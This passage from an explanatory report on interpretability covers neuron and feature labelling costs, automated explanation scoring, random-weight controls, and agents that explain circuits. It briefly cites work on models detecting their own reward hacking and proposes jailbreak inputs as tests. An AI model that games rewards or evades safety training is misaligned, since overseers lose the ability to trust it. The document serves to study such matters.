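The students reported more than one insight a minute, and the biologists perhaps one every 8 to 18 minutes. Much of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as an insight and how hard the data were. In the student experiment, they counted "France produces more wines than the US." Scaling either rate up to the size of a neural network would therefore be a mistake.

### From minutes to person-years

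A simpler calculation starts with a chosen amount of time per unit. With 60 minutes in an hour and 2,000 working hours in a year,

person-years = units × minutes per unit ÷ (60 × 2,000)

Reading the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model at one minute each would take 250 person-years (30,000,000 minutes ÷ 120,000 working minutes per year). The table compares this with two smaller sets of features from earlier in the report.

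| Features | Number | Person-years at 1 minute each | Person-years at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for the single-layer model | 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B in ConceptViz | 425,984 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 250 | 2,500 |

One person could read the first set in under two weeks. The last set would take 250 people a year. If each cost $100,000, the total would be $25 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But a minute per feature is only enough to glance at the strongest examples and write a label, and that kind of reading made the Arabic feature look cleaner than it was. Scoring all 11 bands at a minute each would take 2,750 person-years.

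Studying how the features interact would take far longer. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and reading those at a minute each would take nearly four billion person-years. The features in most pairs are unrelated, so nobody would want to read them all, but a program has to pick out the few pairs that matter before a person can study them.

### What a sample can and can't show

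Nobody needs to read 30 million features to learn what a typical one is like. Suppose an analyst wants to know what proportion *p* of the features have a clear meaning. For a random sample, the number needed to estimate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95 per cent confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

The required sample is largest when *p* = 0.5. A margin of three percentage points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,070 features. At a minute each, that is 18 hours of reading. The number is practically the same for a network with 30 million features as for one with 30 billion. A larger sample doesn't correct the rater's own mistakes, though, such as scoring too generously, which makes the estimate too high.

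Circuits are harder to sample. By the same formula, researchers would need about 800 graphs to confirm, within three percentage points, that graphs succeed on a quarter of prompts. At two hours each, that is 1,600 hours. They would also have to choose the prompts at random from a defined collection, because a success rate measured on prompts that looked promising would not apply to others.

Looking for something rare is another matter. If a fraction *q* of the features are of the kind an analyst is worried about, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* random inspections is

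1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For this to reach 95 per cent, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *q*.

| How common the feature is | Inspections for a 95% chance of meeting one | Time at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 25 years |

If one feature in a million is of interest, a set of 30 million contains 30 of them. If only one feature in the whole set is of interest, the analyst must read 95 per cent of the set, or 28.5 million features, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. That would take about 238 person-years.

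Finding nothing alarming in a sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If someone reads 1,070 random features and none is alarming, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.28 per cent of all the features are alarming. In a set of 30 million, up to about 84,000 could still be alarming.

These figures assume that the analyst always recognises the feature. If half of these features look harmless, perhaps because the worrying examples are in the lower bands, the analyst has to inspect twice as many. People can therefore estimate what is typical of a very large network from a modest sample, but they can't search it exhaustively for something rare.

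### How filters and search change the arithmetic

Analysts rarely pick features at random. If a program can select a group in which one feature in a thousand is worrying, instead of one in a million, the number of inspections falls from 3 million to 3,000. Those would take 50 hours of reading, or just over a week's work for one person.

Attribution graphs already work this way, since only a couple of hundred of Haiku's replacement features are active on an average token. The prompt filters out most features with almost no effort from the analyst. But the analyst sees only the features that the prompt activates, so one that responds to an unusual request will not appear unless somebody thinks to make that request.

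*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a way for researchers to depend less on their choice of prompt. A language model annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, and the researchers then filtered the results for interesting or surprising behaviour. Annotating the graphs by hand, at one to two hours each, would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A filter like this lets people spend their time on the strange cases, provided the language model's annotations show what is strange about them.

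Searching by concept, as in ConceptViz, starts from the features instead. It needs a description of each feature, which machines can write cheaply. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost between $1,300 and $8,500. A person spending a minute on each would need 12.5 years of full-time work. The user then reads perhaps a few dozen matches, but only for concepts they thought to search for.

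An analyst could also start with a coarser set of features. In the study of the single-layer model, broad features split into narrower ones as the researchers trained larger autoencoders. The autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. The version with 4,096 had three, and the version with 16,384 had many more. The researchers suggested that a small set could summarize a large one.

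If 30 million features formed a three-level tree with about 310 branches at each branching point, an analyst could reach any one of them by reading fewer than 1,000 labels. But real features don't form a tree, because some merge as well as split between one size and the next. A rare feature might also leave no trace in the broad category above it, so the analyst would have no reason to open that branch.

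Filters can also reduce the reading needed for each unit. *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, used a model to choose the most informative inputs to show human raters who were judging existing explanations. The raters needed about one-thirteenth as many inputs to reach the same accuracy. If reading inputs took up all of a rater's time, a saving of that size would reduce 250 person-years to about 19, which is still half a career for one person.

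All these methods limit what the analyst can find. If a filter keeps 80 per cent of the features that matter, the analyst will miss the other 20 per cent, however carefully they read what remains. They can check for such misses by sampling the discarded features, and a few hundred inspections will reveal a filter that fails often. Rare misses take far more inspections to detect, by the same arithmetic as before. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a million of the discarded features matter, someone would have to read about 3 million of them and find none that matter.

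## How do language models write explanations of a network's parts, and can the explanations be trusted?

Filters and concept searches save an analyst most of the reading, but they require a description of every unit, and people can't write millions of descriptions. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write them, and the cost has fallen to a few cents or less per unit. Accuracy is now a bigger problem than cost. A description can fit the few passages that activate a unit most strongly but predict poorly what the unit does on other text.

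### Explain, simulate, score

The usual procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 read these passages, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.

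A second copy of GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It received the description and a passage, but not the real activations, and predicted the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values:

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

Here *a*ᵢ is the real activation at token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the prediction, and a bar marks the average over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0.

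Here is how this works for an invented neuron on five tokens. The last three rows give the predictions a simulator might make from three different descriptions of the neuron.

| | See | you | on | Friday | night | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | |
| "Days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| "Days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.99 |
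| "Farewells" | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |

For the description "days of the week", the real activations differ from their average of 3 by −3, −3, −2, 6 and 2. The predictions differ from their average of 2 by −2, −2, −2, 8 and −2. Multiplying these pairs and adding the results gives 60. The squared differences add up to 62 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 60 ÷ √(62 × 80), or 0.85. The score is high even though the description misses the neuron's response to "night".

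Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random passages may not activate a neuron at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on five passages that activated the neuron very strongly and five random ones. This made the test workable but left out most of the weaker activations.

They had a stricter test too, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running. If *D*ₛ is the resulting change in the model's output probabilities, and *D*ₘ is the change when the neuron is stuck at its average value, then

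ablation score = 1 − *D*ₛ ÷ *D*ₘ

If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the average value changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This test measures whether the description's errors affect the model's output, which correlation can't measure, but it required a lot of computation. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

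### How GPT-4 compared with people in 2023

Most of the descriptions scored badly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts their average score at 0.151. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, but OpenAI admitted when it announced the 2023 work that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write descriptions, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. But paying people to describe all 307,200 neurons would have been impractical.

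The low scores may be partly due to the neurons themselves, since no short phrase can describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. To test this, Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the last two steps. The directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore contains directions that GPT-4 can describe. But the search was designed to raise the score, so it doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

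Scores also fell in later layers, and dropped sharply when the model under study was larger. Better explainer models raised scores, but only slowly. Together, these trends made the method look unpromising for describing frontier models.

OpenAI also pointed out that an explanation can correctly describe what activates a neuron without identifying the neuron's purpose. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. "Full stops" would accurately describe its input in either case.

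### Testing whether a description fits all the right texts, and only those

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of OpenAI's best neuron descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. They tested whether each neuron activated on everything its description covered and on nothing else.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that matched it and put each in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether this text matched the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid.

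In this test, an average of 64% of the texts that matched a neuron's description activated the neuron (a precision of 0.64). An average of 50% of the texts that activated a neuron matched its description (a recall of 0.50). One neuron, described as "color-related words", activated on a sentence about a violet and pink sky but not on "shades of magenta". It also activated on a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

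Within this group, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't predict a better result. Huang and colleagues explain why with the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the description looks right, and only a random passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The description will almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years.

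The explanations did worse in causal tests. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a run on a different year. If that neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons played the roles in their descriptions.

Changing one neuron is a harsh test of its description, because a network can spread a job over many neurons. As mentioned earlier, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred neurons to control subject-verb agreement. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that a description is wrong, but someone who edits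 one neuron because of its label will often see no effect.

Huang and colleagues also tried groups of neurons, but only in the test that compares descriptions with activations. They picked 16 neurons with descriptions similar to a given one and trained a simple classifier to combine their activations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a classifier using 16 random neurons. The descriptions helped find relevant neurons, but evidently not by much.

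Explanations in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. "Years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and anyone testing the explanation has to choose one reading. The paper suggests that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. That would remove the ambiguity, but it would also remove the main attraction of written descriptions, which is that anyone can read them.

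### Cheaper tests and trained explainers

Predicting a number for every token was slow. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a pipeline that replaced this with simpler tests. In the detection test, a judge model reads the description and several passages, and picks the ones containing tokens that activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, a program marks some of the tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature.

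Detection is easier to pass than fuzzing. A judge given the description "days of the week" would correctly pick "See you on Friday night" as a passage that activates the invented neuron. The same judge might get it wrong in a fuzzing test with both "Friday" and "night" marked.

EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. EleutherAI also reported that the models' explanations were similar to people's.

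Choi and colleagues, at the non-profit lab Transluce, spent more per unit to get better descriptions. They separately described the positive and negative activations of each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, GPT-4o-mini's candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another candidate listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86.

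Scoring so many candidate descriptions with a large simulator would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a small one to predict activations directly. They then generated 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, used the simulator to choose the best, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like the chosen ones. The trained explainer then wrote 25 candidates for each set of activations in the full model, and the researchers kept the best one.

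For comparison, four experts also tried the task. The one with the best scores, who was one of the authors, went on to describe 100 random neurons. This person spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, could see the simulator's score, and wrote three versions on average. The human descriptions had an average score of 0.55, and the automated ones 0.61. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

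That reverses OpenAI's result from the year before. But the simulator had learned from descriptions much like the ones it was scoring, which may have favoured the explainer. With a general-purpose simulator, the gap was smaller, at 0.38 to 0.34. The explainer also had 25 attempts to the expert's three. Both were trying to raise a simulator's score, so the comparison doesn't show which descriptions a person would find more useful.

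The difference in cost is much clearer. In the table, the expert's time costs $50 an hour, which matches the $100,000 annual salary used earlier.

| Method | Units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 100 neurons | about $3 |
| Earlier automated methods (EleutherAI's estimate) | 1.5 million features | about 13 cents |
| Choi and colleagues | 458,752 neurons | 4.6 cents |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 million features | about 0.6 cents |
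| EleutherAI's pipeline with Llama 3.1 | 1.5 million features | about 0.09 cents |

These prices cover different work. Transluce's includes describing both the positive and negative activations and choosing among the candidate descriptions. Describing both for every neuron would take about 27 person-years at the expert's pace, while Transluce spent about $21,000 in total. Labelling the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model would cost between $26,000 and $1.4 million at the rates in the last three rows.

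Having people check a description can cost far more than having a machine write it. *Beyond Top Activations* put the cost of testing one explanation of one neuron in an image model against a full set of 50,000 images at about $600, with three people rating each image. Checking a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million, and the raters would still make mistakes, which distort the results most when the concept is rare. Most of the evidence about automated descriptions therefore comes from other language models acting as judges.

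Cheap labels also shared a weakness with earlier ones. Choi and colleagues based their descriptions on the strongest activations, but acknowledged that a behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on weaker ones. Their users found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

A sensible way to check an interpretation method is to try it on a network with nothing to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open models, using versions with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies of these models and replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which made the copies useless as language models.

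The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and the random copies. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the descriptions with the fuzzing test. The score was the chance that the judge would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored about 0.5.

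Even a network with random weights treats two occurrences of "Tuesday" in a similar way, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday". A language model will describe that feature correctly, and the description rightly gets a high score. But the score doesn't show that the feature is part of something the network learned to do.

Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the two cases. They calculated how widely each feature spread its activation over different tokens, using entropy:

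*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. It generally stayed lower in the random copies and didn't rise in this way. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, because a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words would also score 3.

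In the smallest Pythia models, the random copies did score noticeably worse than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their single-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is discouraging for work on frontier models, although the largest model tested had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

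The study recommends that researchers routinely report results for a random network alongside those for a trained one. It tested autoencoder features, so it doesn't directly undermine scores for neurons. But a neuron that responds to a single common word is easy to describe for the same reason, and an average score can hide how many neurons are like this.

### Goodfire's agents and the neurons of Qwen

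The most ambitious recent attempt comes from the company Goodfire. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and an online atlas of its neurons, to accompany the essay in which Cammarata argued that networks are "already clean". Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Its neurons are gated, and their activations can be positive or negative.

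Tigges and colleagues first tested which activations matter. Each time the model processed text, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these small networks. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range.

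This finding partly answers the complaint that labels ignore weak activations, since most of those seem to make little difference. But 3 per cent of a million activations is still 30,000, while a typical explainer reads 20 passages. The finding gives researchers a reason to ignore the middle of the range, but not to read only the very strongest activations. An average loss could also hide a much larger effect on some rare kind of text.

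Next, they looked at what each neuron does in its circuits. They traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. A label based on the passages that activated it most strongly would probably miss the tornadoes, and one that treated both modes as equally important would overstate them.

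*NeuronScope* (2026) splits up neurons too, but by the meaning of the texts that activate them. It breaks a neuron's triggers into single conditions, groups the similar ones, and explains each group separately. That can help when a neuron responds to several things, but Goodfire's approach also shows whether the network itself handles them differently.

Tigges and colleagues generated the descriptions with agents that could run experiments on a neuron, whereas the OpenAI procedure had GPT-4 read a fixed set of passages. (Agents that investigate whole circuits are a harder case.) The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways, and the three main results support different conclusions.

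Two of these results came up earlier. A judge model told activating passages from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, and new text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a huge corpus. The third result comes from a simulation test. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

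The simulation result is the best answer so far to the demand for causal tests, because it measures whether a description is good enough to replace the neuron inside the working model. It resembles the ablation score that Bills and colleagues found too expensive to use widely. But the 73 per cent is a share of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair. If that simulation could repair only 80 per cent of the total damage, the result would mean repairing 58 per cent of the total. The test also covered only strong activations, where descriptions work best.

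To write record-breaking text, the model had to go beyond the examples in the corpus, so a description that only summarised a few memorable passages would probably have failed. In an older method called SASC, a language model similarly writes text to match a description, and researchers measure how much the text activates the unit. Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC recovered the right description for 88 per cent of artificial units whose meaning the researchers already knew, and about 67 per cent under harder conditions. The task was made somewhat easier because SASC's reference texts came from the same dataset as the artificial units.

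This kind of test can't show that a description is complete, though. Someone could write a text about Colorado that set a new activation record for the Colorado neuron without learning about the tornadoes.

### What random text makes easy

The 95 per cent figure is the easiest of the three to misread. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado or any other American state. A judge could therefore score well with the description "Colorado", "American states" or "places in the western United States", although these are different claims about the neuron. The judge would need passages on similar topics, such as Utah, to find out which is right.

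A good result on this test also doesn't mean that a judge could use the description to find a rarely active neuron's activations in a large body of text. Suppose the neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages of each kind. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also pick out 4,995 that don't, so only about 2 per cent of its picks would be correct. The false alarm rate may be much lower than 5 per cent, but it can't be worked out from an overall accuracy figure.

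The choice of texts also matters for the other results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked what was in its dataset. The post argued that a theory of neurons should be able to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because safety problems are likely to appear there. It proposed testing on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

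The record-breaking texts slightly weaken this objection, since they produced higher activations than anything in the corpus. But the agents wrote them to activate a known neuron in a way they already expected. A jailbreak may activate neurons in combinations that nobody thought to describe, and testing for that would require a different experiment.

### Who is doing the checking

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an interpretability product, Silico. Its website advertises Silico above research such as *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). OpenAI considered buying the company in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly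 interested in Cammarata, who co-wrote both the Goodfire study and OpenAI's 2023 paper.

Goodfire sells tools for reading networks, so it benefits if networks turn out to be readable, and its researchers chose both the method and the tests. This isn't evidence that the results are wrong, but it does mean that results from other groups would be stronger evidence than another good score from Goodfire.

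There are some independent checks, although the field is small and the groups are not entirely separate. Arora and colleagues found that circuits need no more neurons than autoencoder features, which supports using neurons but doesn't test Goodfire's descriptions. Two of those researchers also worked on Transluce's descriptions. Shone and Dunlap did their work at Anthropic, one of Goodfire's backers. Transluce and Goodfire are among the outside assessors now working at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

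Shone and Dunlap's work supports one of Goodfire's main claims and shows a gap in many of the older labels. They studied both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. So a neuron that activates on a confusing mixture of texts may still have a fairly clear effect each time.

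One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model toward the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call this neuron polysemantic. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name "John". A label that covered both the inputs and the output would be more useful, and the output part takes little compute to get, like the word lists on feature pages.

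Anthropic has also tried a design in which one model turns a whole activation vector into text and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes its use in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The training rewards text that preserves information but doesn't explicitly reward text that is true or easy to understand, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

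The descriptions can also be tested by using them in practice, and they do reasonably well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their strongest passages, their automated descriptions and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Because the descriptions only partly guided the choice, the result doesn't show how well they would work alone. They are probably good enough to help someone find a promising neuron, but a developer who wants to use that neuron to detect harmful text still needs to test it on labelled examples, including the near misses that random text leaves out.

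## Can AI agents run the whole investigation themselves?

To explain a model's behaviour, an analyst has to choose a question, find the components involved, work out what each one does, test the explanation and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Language models working as agents can now attempt each of these steps, and Goodfire's agents combine several of them when they experiment on single neurons. Agents are fairly good at proposing explanations but less reliable at testing them, and researchers have rarely asked one agent to do the whole job.

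### An early agent for image models

MAIA, which researchers at MIT built to study image models, was the first well-known agent to design its own experiments on parts of a network. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, tools that it used by writing short Python programs. One tool fetched the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most. Others generated or edited images so that MAIA could test a guess. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and compare the activations.

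To check MAIA's descriptions, the researchers made 85 artificial neurons whose triggers they knew. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Experts described a quarter of these neurons with the same tools as MAIA. Human judges then saw the correct answer with two descriptions and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to the expert's 53 per cent of the time, nearly a tie. When the alternative came from an older method that labelled neurons in a single pass, they preferred MAIA's description 73 per cent of the time and the expert's 83 per cent of the time.

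MAIA also helped improve an image classifier. The classifier had learned four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background, so it did badly when the backgrounds changed. MAIA experimented on 50 of the classifier's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A new final layer that used only those 22 raised accuracy on the changed backgrounds from 73 to 84 per cent. Picking 22 neurons by a standard statistical method raised it to only 76 per cent.

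MAIA still needed a person to steer it. It tended to interpret results in favour of its existing guess, and it drew conclusions from too few images. As a partial remedy, the researchers let it send images to a new copy of GPT-4V that had not been shown the earlier guesses.

### Explaining circuits that people had already explained

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, applied the same idea to circuits in language models. They took six circuits from published studies, ranging from 8 to 64 attention heads, and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each. The agent had to work out what each component did.

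The best-known of these tasks is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The agent had 20 such prompts and three main tools. It could view a head's attention weights, patch activations from one prompt into another, and use the logit lens, which converts an internal state into the words it most resembles, much as PatchLens does.

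The agent studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. For example, it wrote a new prompt about a company sending a proposal to a client to test whether one head dealt with people giving things or with grammatical roles in general. It used an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component, or 6,382 calls in all. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to share a function.

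GPT-5 scored the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published description for that circuit. The agent's descriptions were fairly close to the experts' but seldom agreed with them completely. A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of results from the same tools, covering ten prompts, and Claude wrote its description in one pass without running its own experiments.

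So either the agent's experiments added little or the test couldn't detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the test.

### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

The answers may have been in Claude's training data. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number and explained what each one did. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the published circuit. The problem would have been easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording, and still got some components wrong.

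To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results by mixing them with a shuffled copy:

result shown = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once the noise level *α* passed 0.7, for both the agent and the one-pass system. The noise would have made little difference if Claude had been reciting the paper, so both systems were using the evidence. At lower levels of noise, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may still have been able to see the pattern, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

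Guessing is a problem even for circuits that Claude has not memorised. For example, one task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains, and Claude could guess a procedure similar to the published one without running any experiments. The scoring also made lucky matches fairly likely, because each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions. With two to choose from, a judge matching at random would be right half the time.

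The published answers were sometimes doubtful too. An earlier study had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label is therefore only partly right, but an agent that pointed this out would have lost marks for disagreeing with the earlier study.

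Comparing only the final answers also leaves out how the agent reached them. An agent that tested its hypothesis on unfamiliar prompts has better grounds for it than one that guessed correctly, but both get the same score.

### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely affect the model. Part of a head's weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the rest determine what information it passes on. The researchers exchanged these parts separately and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved each time. They defined the distance between two heads as the average of the two changes:

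distance = ½ × (*D*ₐ + *D*ₚ)

Here *D*ₐ is the change in the predictions from exchanging the weights used for attending, and *D*ₚ is the change from exchanging the weights used for passing on information.

The next step is to check whether each head is closer to its own group than to the others, using a standard measure called the silhouette score:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

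Here *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. For example, a head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 would score (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A negative score means the head behaves more like those in another group. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
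|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random but clearly worse than the experts' in three of the five circuits. This result makes the agent look worse than the comparison with published descriptions did. The experts' groups did not score very highly either, so heads that researchers group together are often only roughly interchangeable.

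In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher swap scores also tended to match the experts' groupings more closely, which suggests that the test measures something real. But it tests only the grouping, so an agent that correctly put three heads together and then misdescribed what all three did would score just as well.

### Circuits that nobody could have memorised

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memorised and doubtful answers by using circuits built to order. For each circuit, a person writes a short program, a compiler turns it into a transformer, and further training makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The researchers annotated 84 of these circuits, with 163 components in total,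 to make a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. They left out the IOI circuits because a model might have memorised them.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Given "c, x, a", it returns 0, ½ and ⅓. In the transformer, an MLP marks each x and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Most circuits in the benchmark are about this simple. The average circuit has two components, and the largest has ten.

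The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It observes a component's activations and proposes a hypothesis. Then it writes and runs code that changes the component, to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. It then assigns each component one of five general roles, describes it in words and states what the whole circuit does.

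Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They also hand-scored the quality of the planned experiments for 17 of the components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
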